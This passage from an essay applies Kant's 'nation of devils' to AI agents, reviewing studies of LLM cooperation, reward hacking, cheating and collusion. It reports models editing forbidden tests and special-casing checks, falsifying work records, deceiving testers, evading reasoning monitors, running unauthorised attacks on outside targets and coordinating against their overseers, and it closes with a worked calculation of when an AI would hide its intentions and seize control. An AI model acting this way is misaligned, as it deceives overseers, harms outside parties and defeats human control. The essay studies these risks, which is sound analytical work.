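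Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models that choice by recreating the experiment in which players move between groups, with seven agents and 15 rounds. As in the human version, each agent earned 52 a round if all gave everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody gave anything. The first three models below are ordinary models and the other four are reasoning models; "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does.

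| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing the group with penalties | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (high), one run | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview, one run | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

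The reasoning models gave less and mostly earned less. Explaining one of its choices, o1-mini wrote that the group without penalties had no way to enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would maximise its payoff. That was true within the group, but it could have moved to the group with penalties, and its agents ended up slightly poorer than if nobody had ever given or punished. Staying may be less foolish than it looks, because a selfish agent gains from joining a group with penalties only if somebody else pays for the punishing, and an agent surrounded by copies of itself has little reason to expect that.

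The ordinary models cooperated for reasons that would not persuade a devil. They hardly used punishment. Human players gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while GPT-4o gave none and Llama gave about one for every 17 rewards. Llama justified giving all its tokens by saying that this would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is false unless the others respond with rewards or penalties, because in a group of seven each token Llama gave returned only 0.23 of a token to it. Some of its generosity may therefore have come from an arithmetic mistake that a better reasoner would have corrected.

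Poor reasoning can ruin cooperation too. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, models shared a resource they could use up. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the smaller models kept exhausting it despite good intentions. An agent needs some understanding to see that a resource will run out, and a little more to see that it could keep taking while others conserve.

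These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Affonso's newer results make it doubtful that reasoning always reduces cooperation. Even in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost as often with extended reasoning as without it, so the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

### Penalties that miss their target

The human experiments depended on players who punished free riders, and more recent studies find that models do this badly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares groups of models with human groups. In a public goods game, eight of 11 models gave about as much as people do in the first round, but their contributions did not then decline as people's do. Costly punishment raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed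 a comparison. Contributions fell most steeply among the models that punished most, and stayed constant only in the two that never punished.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation for models of any size, apparently because they often punished the wrong players. They were not taking revenge, since the models most prone to punishing the wrong players did so in the first round, before anyone had punished them. A model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) chose its targets better, punishing mostly low contributors.

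A penalty deters people from breaking a rule only if breaking it makes the penalty more likely. Suppose a player expects to lose 6 tokens a round to random punishment, whether he contributes or not. He still does better by keeping his tokens, so the punishment makes him poorer without giving him a reason to contribute. The models' errors therefore undermine the rule. Such agents could know that their society needs penalties, set them up and end up worse off.

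### Textbooks and prompts

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks and articles, and language models are trained on large amounts of text, so a model's choice in one of these games may repeat what it learned about the game in training. In an experiment in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two players decided how much of $100 to put into a pot that would grow by 30 per cent. One model wrote that this was "a classic game theory scenario", named the public goods game and added that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing.

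Imitation could make a model more or less cooperative, because the same literature also shows that cooperation benefits players in repeated games. Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds partly for this reason. Affonso labelled the two options with neutral letters so that words like "cooperate" would not suggest an answer, but a model could still recognise the payoffs.

An agent can learn the answer from a book and still understand it. Students who take part in these experiments have read books too, and a devil who learned from history that lawless states collapse would have learned something useful. He understands the lesson if he can apply it to a situation the book does not describe. Most of these experiments use the textbook games themselves, so they do not test this.

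Small changes to a game or its description can also alter the result. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated more when it had more to give. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took one model that had cooperated and one that had not, and tested both with changed rules and with a version told as a story, the difference between the two largely remained. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality he assigned to each model, but did not do so on a large scale. His percentages therefore describe how models play one version of the game and may not predict how they would behave in a real negotiation.

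### Are the models devils at all?

The most serious objection is that the models may not be selfish. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further, usually to be helpful and considerate. If a model cooperates because of that training, its behavior isn't evidence of whether intelligence leads selfish agents, such as Kant's devils, to accept common rules.

Affonso's results give this objection some support. The models had such similar strategic skills that the differences between developers would be hard to explain if models cooperated only because they had worked out that it benefited them. Anthropic's models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's training method, which uses a written set of principles, is responsible, but he could only compare finished models. A proper test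 would be to train two copies of the same model differently and compare how they play.

A model that cheats is not necessarily a devil either. Experimenters usually pay human players according to their scores, but a model gains nothing from its points. When it keeps all its tokens, it may be treating the game as an exercise and giving the textbook answer. GPT-5 Nano gave the textbook answer for a single round in all ten rounds, which would have scored 18 points less against tit-for-tat than the best plan. Its choices are not evidence that it has ends of its own, or enough understanding to pursue them, as a devil does.

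Experimenters could address part of the problem by telling every model to maximise its own score. They could then compare weaker and stronger models, letting them choose whether to join a group with penalties and sometimes allowing them to cheat unseen. If the stronger models joined the group more readily and cheated only when nobody could notice, greater intelligence would have made them more like Kant's devils. The experiment would not show what ends the models have when nobody assigns them any.

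People are not devils, but the experiments on them do more to separate prudence from kindness. The more intelligent groups lost their advantage when the future became less certain, and free riders began contributing fully as soon as they joined a group with penalties. Both changes are what we would expect from selfish agents who understand their situation. We would not expect such agents to punish others at a loss to themselves, however, and neither experiment shows that intelligence can replace the willingness to do so.

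Trained kindness might replace it among AI agents, if the kindness lasted. But a developer's next model may not behave like its last one. For example, GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time, but the newer GPT-5 Nano almost never did.

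## Does greater intelligence help agents find ways around the rules?

A devil with enough understanding to see why he needs the law may also see how to get around it. More capable AI models can find more ways around a rule, but they do not always use them. In some tests the strongest models cheat most, while in others newer models cheat less than older ones, and a developer's training methods seem to matter at least as much as a model's ability. Evidence about people is harder to interpret because those who get around rules most successfully often pay experts to help them.

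### Evasion, loopholes and lobbying

A shopkeeper who wants to pay less tax can hide some of his sales, which is illegal and works only while nobody finds out. He can also use a loophole, such as reorganising his business to qualify for a lower rate, which follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. Or he can lobby to change the law, or persuade the inspector to interpret the law generously.

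These methods require different abilities, so an agent might be good at one and hopeless at the others. To hide sales, the shopkeeper has to predict where an inspector will look. To find a loophole, he has to read the statute closely and think of transactions its drafters overlooked. Lobbying depends on knowing what politicians want.

Loopholes are an awkward case for Kant. A shopkeeper who rearranges his business around a gap in the tax code acts legally in the strict sense. But Kant also requires the devils to behave in public as if they had no wish to exempt themselves from the law, and someone without that wish would not have rearranged his business this way. Kant's publicity test does not rule out a loophole that legislators know about and leave open, because the test catches only schemes that depend on secrecy.

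Figures on who evades tax reflect motive and opportunity much more than intelligence. Rich people have the most tax to save and can afford the best accountants and lawyers, so a dull heir may escape more tax than a brilliant engineer whose employer reports her salary to the tax office. Criminal records are also a poor guide to whether intelligence helps, because they cover only the people who got caught. If clever offenders escape more often, the average convict will be less intelligent than the average offender.

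A fair test would measure people's intelligence and give them all the same chance to cheat. For example, an experimenter could ask them to roll a die in private and pay them one coin for each point they report. Honest reports average 3.5, so a large group that averages 4.5 almost certainly includes liars, even though nobody can tell who they are. Comparing groups by intelligence could show whether more intelligent people are more willing to lie, but not whether they are better at it, because this lie takes no skill and carries no risk.

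In Kant's nation of devils, a devil who can pay a clever adviser does not need to be clever himself, so a few very able devils could help the whole nation get around its laws. At present, the high price of good advice limits how many people can get around laws this way.

### A race with the legislature

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI will find loopholes in tax codes and regulations faster than legislators can close them.

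Suppose tax advisers find two new loopholes a month and the legislature takes 18 months to close each one. About 36 known loopholes will be open at any time. If AI systems find 20 a month and the legislature works no faster, the number rises to about 360. Now suppose the legislature also uses AI, and spots each loophole and drafts an amendment in four months instead of ten, but debate and voting still take eight. Each loophole then stays open for 12 months, and about 240 are open at any time.

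The calculation assumes that the supply of loopholes never runs out. A tax code contains a limited number, and a fast search might use them up, although amendments that close old loopholes can open new ones. A legislature could also search a bill for loopholes before voting on it, but a taxpayer needs only one that the search missed. If a bill contains 20 loopholes and the search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

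Some countries let courts disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, so the legislature no longer has to foresee every scheme. But this makes the law less predictable and gives judges more discretion, which they would sell if they were devils. Legislators who are devils may also leave a loophole open if its users pay them to.

### Tests that no honest model can pass

AI developers face a similar problem, called reward hacking, when a model earns a high score on a task without doing what they intended. Reward hacking is convenient to study in programming because programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that compare the code's output with the correct answer. A model can pass the tests without writing code that works.

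In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered unit tests to contradict the written description of the task. The description might specify a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on 349 tasks from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9 per cent of the time on a set of shorter programming problems.

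More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend. On the tasks from real projects, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70 per cent of the time, while the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated 54 and 48 per cent. OpenAI's models improved less from one generation to the next.

The researchers had also forbidden the models to change the tests. The Claude models usually cheated by breaking this rule. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 often cheated without changing the tests, by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or code whose output counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. When the researchers undid all changes to the tests before scoring, this stopped the first kind of cheating but not the second.

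Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, but 1 per cent of the time when they told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. A difference in ability cannot explain the change, because the model was the same. On the tasks from real projects, stricter instructions reduced its cheating only from 66 to 54 per cent.

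Giving the models a formal way to give up worked better there. When they could end a task by asking for a human to step in, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The deterrence condition suggests why this option might help. A model with an impossible task fails if it works honestly or if it is caught cheating. If it cares only about its score, it loses nothing by cheating, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. An acceptable way to stop gives it an alternative to failing.

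Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, came closer to testing Kant's devils, because they gave each model a goal of its own and then an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. An agent that wants to keep certain files might be told to delete "some" of them, delete only one, and claim to have obeyed. Proprietary models and the stronger openly available ones could find and exploit such ambiguities. Those that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict between the goals. Greater ability does seem to help an agent find a way around an instruction it has a reason to avoid.

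### Do more capable models cheat more?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs cybersecurity tests in which an AI model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. AISI concludes that training methods, and not just raw capability, substantially affect cheating.

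The two studies may disagree partly because AISI counted attempts to cheat, while Zhong and colleagues counted only successes. Suppose two models each try to cheat on half their tasks, and the weaker one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the stronger one in four-fifths. They would successfully cheat on 10 and 40 per cent of their tasks, although they are equally dishonest. Consistent with this explanation, Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because cheating in a large program requires some understanding of it.

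Cheating can also distort the measurement of capability itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

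| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

The uncertainty around the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

It is hard to say whether capable models cheat more, because a model that cheats undetected will look more capable than it is. This problem may affect *ImpossibleBench*, which measured each model's ability by its score on the original, unaltered tests. An AI monitor flagged some runs on those tests as suspicious, and most of the flagged runs that Zhong and colleagues inspected involved cheating. Part of the apparent link between capability and cheating could therefore come from models cheating on both the original and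 the altered tests.

### Rules about where an agent may act

Some rules limit which systems an agent may touch. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulation where they could carry out *supply chain attacks*, which corrupt software that other people's programs rely on. The task did not call for such attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29.2 per cent. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were allowed, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside them.

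Some of Astra's conduct resembled the shopkeeper's attempt to persuade the inspector. It used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. These requests suggest that it recognised a limit. But the reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. No careful person would have taken this as consent, yet Astra sometimes did, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

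Skill partly explains the differences between the models, since completing an attack requires both willingness and ability. But Astra also engaged in a wider range of unauthorised activity than the other two, and at a higher rate, which skill alone does not explain. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and it warned that models might behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation.

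In this simulation, Astra, the most capable of the three models, completed the most attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable widely released model and the first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The simulation is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in ordinary work, where an attack would seldom help it. For a state of devils, however, the rare opportunity matters more, because a general can overthrow the state in a single coup after years of loyal service.

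The models that break rules most often in one situation don't always do so in another. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations went outside the limits of the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, though most came from one agent's sustained effort. Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, but here it took only the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs.

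The limits could also have been clearer. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. As OpenAI explains, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not specify what they could do on the internet. AISI lists this as a possible contributing cause. An evaluator who wants to learn whether a model breaks rules has to state the rules first, although a human intruder could hardly excuse an attack on strangers by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

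### Cooperation against the rule-makers

In the laboratory games described in the previous section, agents cooperated or cheated in groups where every member gained from cooperation. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated against the people who had set their rules.

OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents using the board at the time of the attack took part, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

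The agents seem to have wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a general way to get a passing score without earning it, and this search led to the attack. They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

The agents were remarkably cooperative. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the rest. One of Kant's devils would have let others run these experiments and then used the results. The agents also divided up the work, and one agent made about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone.

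Collusion is a serious problem for any system that relies on agents checking one another. Hurwicz's circle of guards fails if the guards agree to split the treasure. Kant's selfish devils might struggle to keep such an agreement, because each would be tempted to betray the others for a reward. Agents willing to take risks for their accomplices would find it easier. A tendency to cooperate is good for a state only if agents also cooperate with the people who make the rules and the people the rules protect.

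The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. Rather than stop cheating, they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Because honest work could not pass an impossible task, the prospect of inspection gave these agents a reason to hide what they did, not to obey the rules.

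The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They relied on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so some finer details may be wrong.

### Capability or training?

These cases suggest that a model's capability determines which ways around a rule it can find, while its training and instructions strongly influence whether it looks for them. The newer Claude models were more capable than Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less, most likely because of their training. Choi and colleagues gave the models in their experiment a motive to look for ways around the rules, and the stronger models were the ones that could act on it.

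OpenAI's recent models come close to a direct comparison of one model trained in different ways. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived testers more than earlier models and used outside tools without permission. OpenAI planned to train Astra's successors from the same *base model*, the version before the later stages of training, and to reward them for correct behaviour.

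A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have behaved better than the one OpenAI cancelled. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developer intends. If GPT-6.2 Astra and the cancelled model came from the same base, retraining probably caused the improvement. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

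A model that appears to cheat less may have learned to hide its cheating better. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of its tasks and a monitor catches 60 per cent of these cases, so the measured rate is 12 per cent. If its successor cheats just as often but the monitor catches only 30 per cent of cases, the measured rate falls to 6 per cent.

METR raises the same worry about Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Training can teach this by accident, because a developer who penalises every cheat he catches rewards both honesty and the cheating he misses. METR credits OpenAI with not training Sol on the content of its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure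 on Sol to hide its intentions there.

Better measurement would help distinguish honesty from concealment, but asking the models is not enough. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and others considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. OpenAI (2026) tracks how often its models reason about their graders, but counts only the reasoning they write down.

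### AI on the rule-makers' side

Rule-makers can use AI to catch cheating too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool based on a language model to search the records of its past evaluations. The tool found several cases in which models had obtained solutions improperly or exploited the way CAISI graded them, and staff then checked each one. AISI used a similar monitor for its July study. It announced that month that its engineers had also used advanced models to look for mistakes in the setup of their research platform, much as a legislature might check a bill for loopholes before voting on it.

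More capable monitors catch more cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42 to 50 per cent of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected from real software projects, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 detected 57 to 65 per cent. The monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent on the shorter problems. Intelligence therefore helps monitors as well as cheats, but monitoring gets harder as the work becomes more complex. In one case, a model justified a cheat by saying that older programs would still need the behaviour, and Opus 4 accepted the excuse.

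Unlike legislatures, developers can often change a rule the same day. Zhong and colleagues could block every change to their tests without a debate or a vote. But stronger restrictions can get in the way of honest work. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated successful cheating but made the models worse at solving the original tasks. Developers can also close only the gaps they know about, and agents that share a message board can all use a gap as soon as one of them finds it.

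Using AI monitors also brings back the guardian problem, because somebody has to make sure the monitor does its job. If a developer assigned one copy of a model to watch another, both would share any tendency to put the score before the rules. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR in its evaluation of Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

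## Does AI far more capable than people meet Kant's conditions?

Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all tasks, including planning and persuasion, would have the understanding Kant requires of his devils, but it might not share their reasons for wanting common laws. A devil needs laws because the others can hurt him, and he obeys them because the others together are stronger than he is. These conditions would fail only if AI were so much more capable than people that they could neither harm it nor withhold anything it needed. But people could lose the protection of the law much sooner, if AI systems kept rules among themselves that excluded people, or if governments and companies stopped needing people.

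An AI with lasting respect for people would not be a devil in Kant's sense, and it would be much easier to govern than one that pursued its own ends as prudently as a devil does.

### Would it need laws that people share?

Kant says that the devils need universal laws for their preservation, but he doesn't explain why. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), traces the need to five facts. People are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in power, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and self-control. Hart stresses that these facts could have been different. For example, some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If people were like that, the most obvious reason for a law against killing would disappear.

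An AI might be hard to destroy even without a shell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Destroying one copy may leave a thousand others running. An AI that cares about some result in the world, rather than its own continued existence, needs only one copy to carry on the work. An AI that cared nothing for its own future would resemble the devils Hart mentions in passing, who destroy others "reckless of the cost to themselves" and among whom he thinks no rules could hold.

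For now, AI depends on people in other ways. It runs on chips and electricity, and people build the factories, operate the power stations and repair the cables. An AI that threw society into chaos might soon lose its electricity, which gives it a selfish reason to want order.

That reason has limits. A farmer depends on his horse but does not need laws that the horse agrees to, because the horse cannot go on strike. Electricity workers can strike, so they have something to bargain with, but an AI could also plan to replace them with machines. Hume considers complete independence in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that if each person could survive and have children entirely alone, nobody would be capable of justice, and everyone would prefer himself to all others whenever they competed. An AI would have to run a whole industrial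 economy without human help to become that independent.

AI far more capable than people would still have plenty to dispute with them. Hume thought that justice would be pointless if everything were abundant, but AI would not make land or energy limitless. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for both. People and AI would therefore have something to make rules about, but whether they settled their disputes by law or by force would depend on each side's strength.

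Kant's argument from right does not depend on need or strength. In one footnote, he says that two parties are in a state of war, which they ought to leave, even if only one of them can physically affect the other. In another, he imagines a great Aeon, the most sublime being in the world short of God. If he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own positions, he sees no reason why he should only have to obey while the Aeon has the right to command. On this view, people and superhuman AI ought to live under equal laws however unequal their abilities, but this obligation gives a devil no motive to accept such laws.

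### The weakest and the strongest

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mental ability than in strength. Superhuman AI would by definition end that mental equality. It would also weaken Hobbes's argument about strength, because plots depend on outwitting the victim and alliances depend on trust among the allies.

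A secret alliance also becomes harder to form as the opponent gets stronger, because more people must keep the secret. Suppose each plotter has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it. Six people plotting against a bully then have a 94 per cent chance of surprising him. If defeating an opponent takes 100 people, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and if it takes 500, the chance is below 1 per cent. An AI that could read people's messages and offer each plotter a better deal would reduce these odds further. An open alliance does not need secrecy, but it gives the AI time to prepare and to divide its opponents.

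To consider what the weaker side could expect, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He says people should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would own things only by permission. *Hume on Resentment* identifies a further condition on justice here, that people owe it only to members of a society of more-or-less equals. The relevant equality is the ability to make others feel one's resentment.

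If AI became strong enough, people would be in the position of these creatures and could rely only on the AI's kindness. An AI like Kant's devils would have no kindness to rely on.

Hume's own examples complicate this. He says Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine they owed those peoples nothing, and that they abandoned even humanity in their treatment of them. The stronger side may therefore act as if the weaker were helpless when it is not. Hume also observes that men together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women commonly break up this alliance through charm and persuasion. People might similarly play rival AI systems off against one another, though this would be difficult if the systems were better at persuasion than people are.

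Hart explains that penalties work because the people willing to obey the law are normally stronger than any likely combination of offenders. If some offenders were vastly stronger, trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection. Hart expects several strong men to emerge, each with his own followers. They would sometimes fight, but might accept some rules on matters not worth fighting about.

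But being more capable than each individual is not enough to create this situation. Hart's condition is that nobody can dominate the others for long without help, so an AI has to be compared with everyone else combined. A single AI that planned far better than any person might still lose to a few governments acting together. Rough equality therefore fails for a single system only if the gap in ability is extreme. A million copies of a moderately superior AI, all working towards the same end, could end rough equality even if each copy were less capable than that single system would need to be.

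### When seizing control would pay

Suppose an AI earns 3 coins a round by trading with people under common laws, and gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Trade is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 coins to it. If it seized control, it would take 5 coins a round for ever, which is worth 50. The attempt costs 10 whether or not it succeeds, and if it fails, the AI also loses its trade. If *s* is the chance of success, seizing control pays when

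50*s* − 10 > 30,

which means when *s* is above 0.8. An AI with a 70 per cent chance of winning would therefore keep the law out of prudence. The table shows how that threshold moves when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Trade with people brings only 1 coin a round | 0.40 |
| The attempt costs 20 coins | 1.00 |
| The AI gives the next round a weight of 0.99 | 0.62 |
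| The developer will replace the AI after this round unless it seizes control | 0.26 |

An AI that seizes control gains for ever, so patience does not deter it as it deterred the two farmers, who would have gained once from stealing and then lost for ever. The more the AI cares about the future, the less the one-off loss from the attempt matters, so in this example the threshold falls towards 0.6, the ratio of 3 coins to 5.

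Harsher punishment would not help much, because an AI that fails in an attempt already loses all its future trade, and people may have nothing more to take. Raising the cost of an attempt is more promising, and other AI systems could help by guarding computer networks and watching for preparations. If they raised the cost from 10 to 20, the AI would gain nothing from an attempt even if it were certain to succeed. But the guards would have to be nearly as capable as the AI they were watching, and they would need a reason not to join it.

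An AI may also obey the law because it expects a better opportunity to seize control later. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 in the next round. Trying now is worth 15 coins, and trading forever is worth 30. Trading for one round and then trying to seize control is worth 3 + 0.9 × 35 = 34.5. The AI would obey every law today, and people could not tell from its conduct that it planned to break them.

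Writers on AI risk call a lead great enough to overcome all opposition a *decisive strategic advantage*. Kulveit and colleagues describe the usual fear that an AI with goals that conflict with people's might deceive people for a while, then act abruptly to secure such an advantage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those whose accounts of catastrophe involve AI rapidly seizing control. In the example, an AI with a decisive advantage has a chance of success close to 1, so the law restrains it only if even a successful attempt would involve large losses or if people have a lot to offer it.

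Whether one system could get so far ahead depends on how fast AI improves. A system six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Gradual progress therefore makes rivals more likely to remain strong enough to resist, and gives governments more time to respond.

Having several comparable systems would also make seizing control less attractive. A system that tried it alone would have to defeat the others, which might prefer to go on trading with people. If two systems joined forces and split the 50 coins, each would get at most 25, less than the 30 that trade is worth. But if the prize were 100 coins, each partner's share would again be 50, more than trade is worth. Systems from the same few developers may also act alike, which would make them less likely to check one another.

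### What Kant expected of states

Kant had already considered agents who could refuse a common power, because he thought states were in this position. He reasoned that states, like individuals, should give up their lawless freedom and form a state of peoples that would eventually include the whole world. But he observed that they do not want to, and that each state takes pride in being under no external coercion. He also argued that because states already have laws of their own, they have outgrown the right of others to force them into a wider constitution.

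Kant therefore settled for a federation, which he called a "negative surrogate" for a world republic. Its members agree to keep the peace but do not submit to common laws backed by force. He warned that hostility could break out at any time. He added that politicians constantly cited theorists of international law, such as Hugo Grotius, but that no state had ever abandoned a plan because of their arguments.

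A superhuman AI would be more like one of these states than like a citizen, especially if it consisted of many copies that already kept order among themselves. People might be able to make a treaty with it but not bring it under a common police force. Such a treaty would last as long as both sides found it worth keeping. In the example of trade and seizure, it would last until the AI's chance of a successful seizure rose above 0.8.

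Kant preferred independent states, even in a state of war with one another, to a single power that ruled the world, because he thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He expected a world monarchy to become a soulless despotism and finally to collapse into anarchy. This may no longer hold if AI governs. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems can work without rest and apply policies more consistently than human officials. A despotism that did not weaken with distance might not collapse, so people could not count on outlasting it.

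### An order among AI systems

Kant's conditions do not specify who belongs to the nation, so a group of AI systems might meet all of them with no people as members. Each system could need rules to stop the others from taking its computers, each might be secretly inclined to break those rules, and the others could punish it if it did. Their state could succeed completely by Kant's standard while people lived in its territory without being citizens, as animals live in ours.

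Hume explains why rules might stop at a society's edge. In his account, they first govern a family, then a society of several families. If that society has no contact with others, its rules are useless outside it and lose their force. When societies begin to trade, the boundaries of justice widen because each side benefits from treating the other fairly. By this reasoning, AI systems would include people in their rules for as long as treating people fairly was useful.

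Suppose ten AI systems trade with one another. If one of them steals 5 coins from another, the other nine stop trading with it and it loses far more than it took. If it steals 5 coins from a person who cannot retaliate, the other systems have no reason to stop trading with it. The rule against stealing is then self-enforcing only among the AI systems.

A system that earned money from human customers might object if another system robbed them. This would give people some protection, but only the kind a farmer gives sheep for their wool. Kant condemned European rulers for treating people in similar ways. He argued that a ruler who acquires another state by purchase or inheritance treats a people as a thing, and that one who hires out troops for somebody else's war uses his subjects as objects.

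Europe's dealings with other continents show that the powerful can live under law among themselves while plundering everyone else. Kant writes that the trading states of Europe treated America and the Cape as lands belonging to nobody, because the inhabitants "counted as nothing to them". He adds that the violence was unprofitable, since all the trading companies were close to collapse. AI systems could therefore treat people excluded from their law the same way, even if doing so brought the systems no profit.

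Kant thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such visitors. Japan let in only the Dutch and kept them, like prisoners, away from its people. People could similarly limit which networks and machines an AI can reach, but only while they have the power to keep it out.

AI systems might also prefer to leave people's rights alone. If they abandoned existing property law, they would have to agree on how to divide what people owned, and they might fight over it. This reason is weaker if they can easily agree on new rules.

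Exclusion requires only that AI systems can coordinate with one another and cheat people without suffering for it. They do not have to be far more capable than people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could already coordinate, although they were not superhuman.

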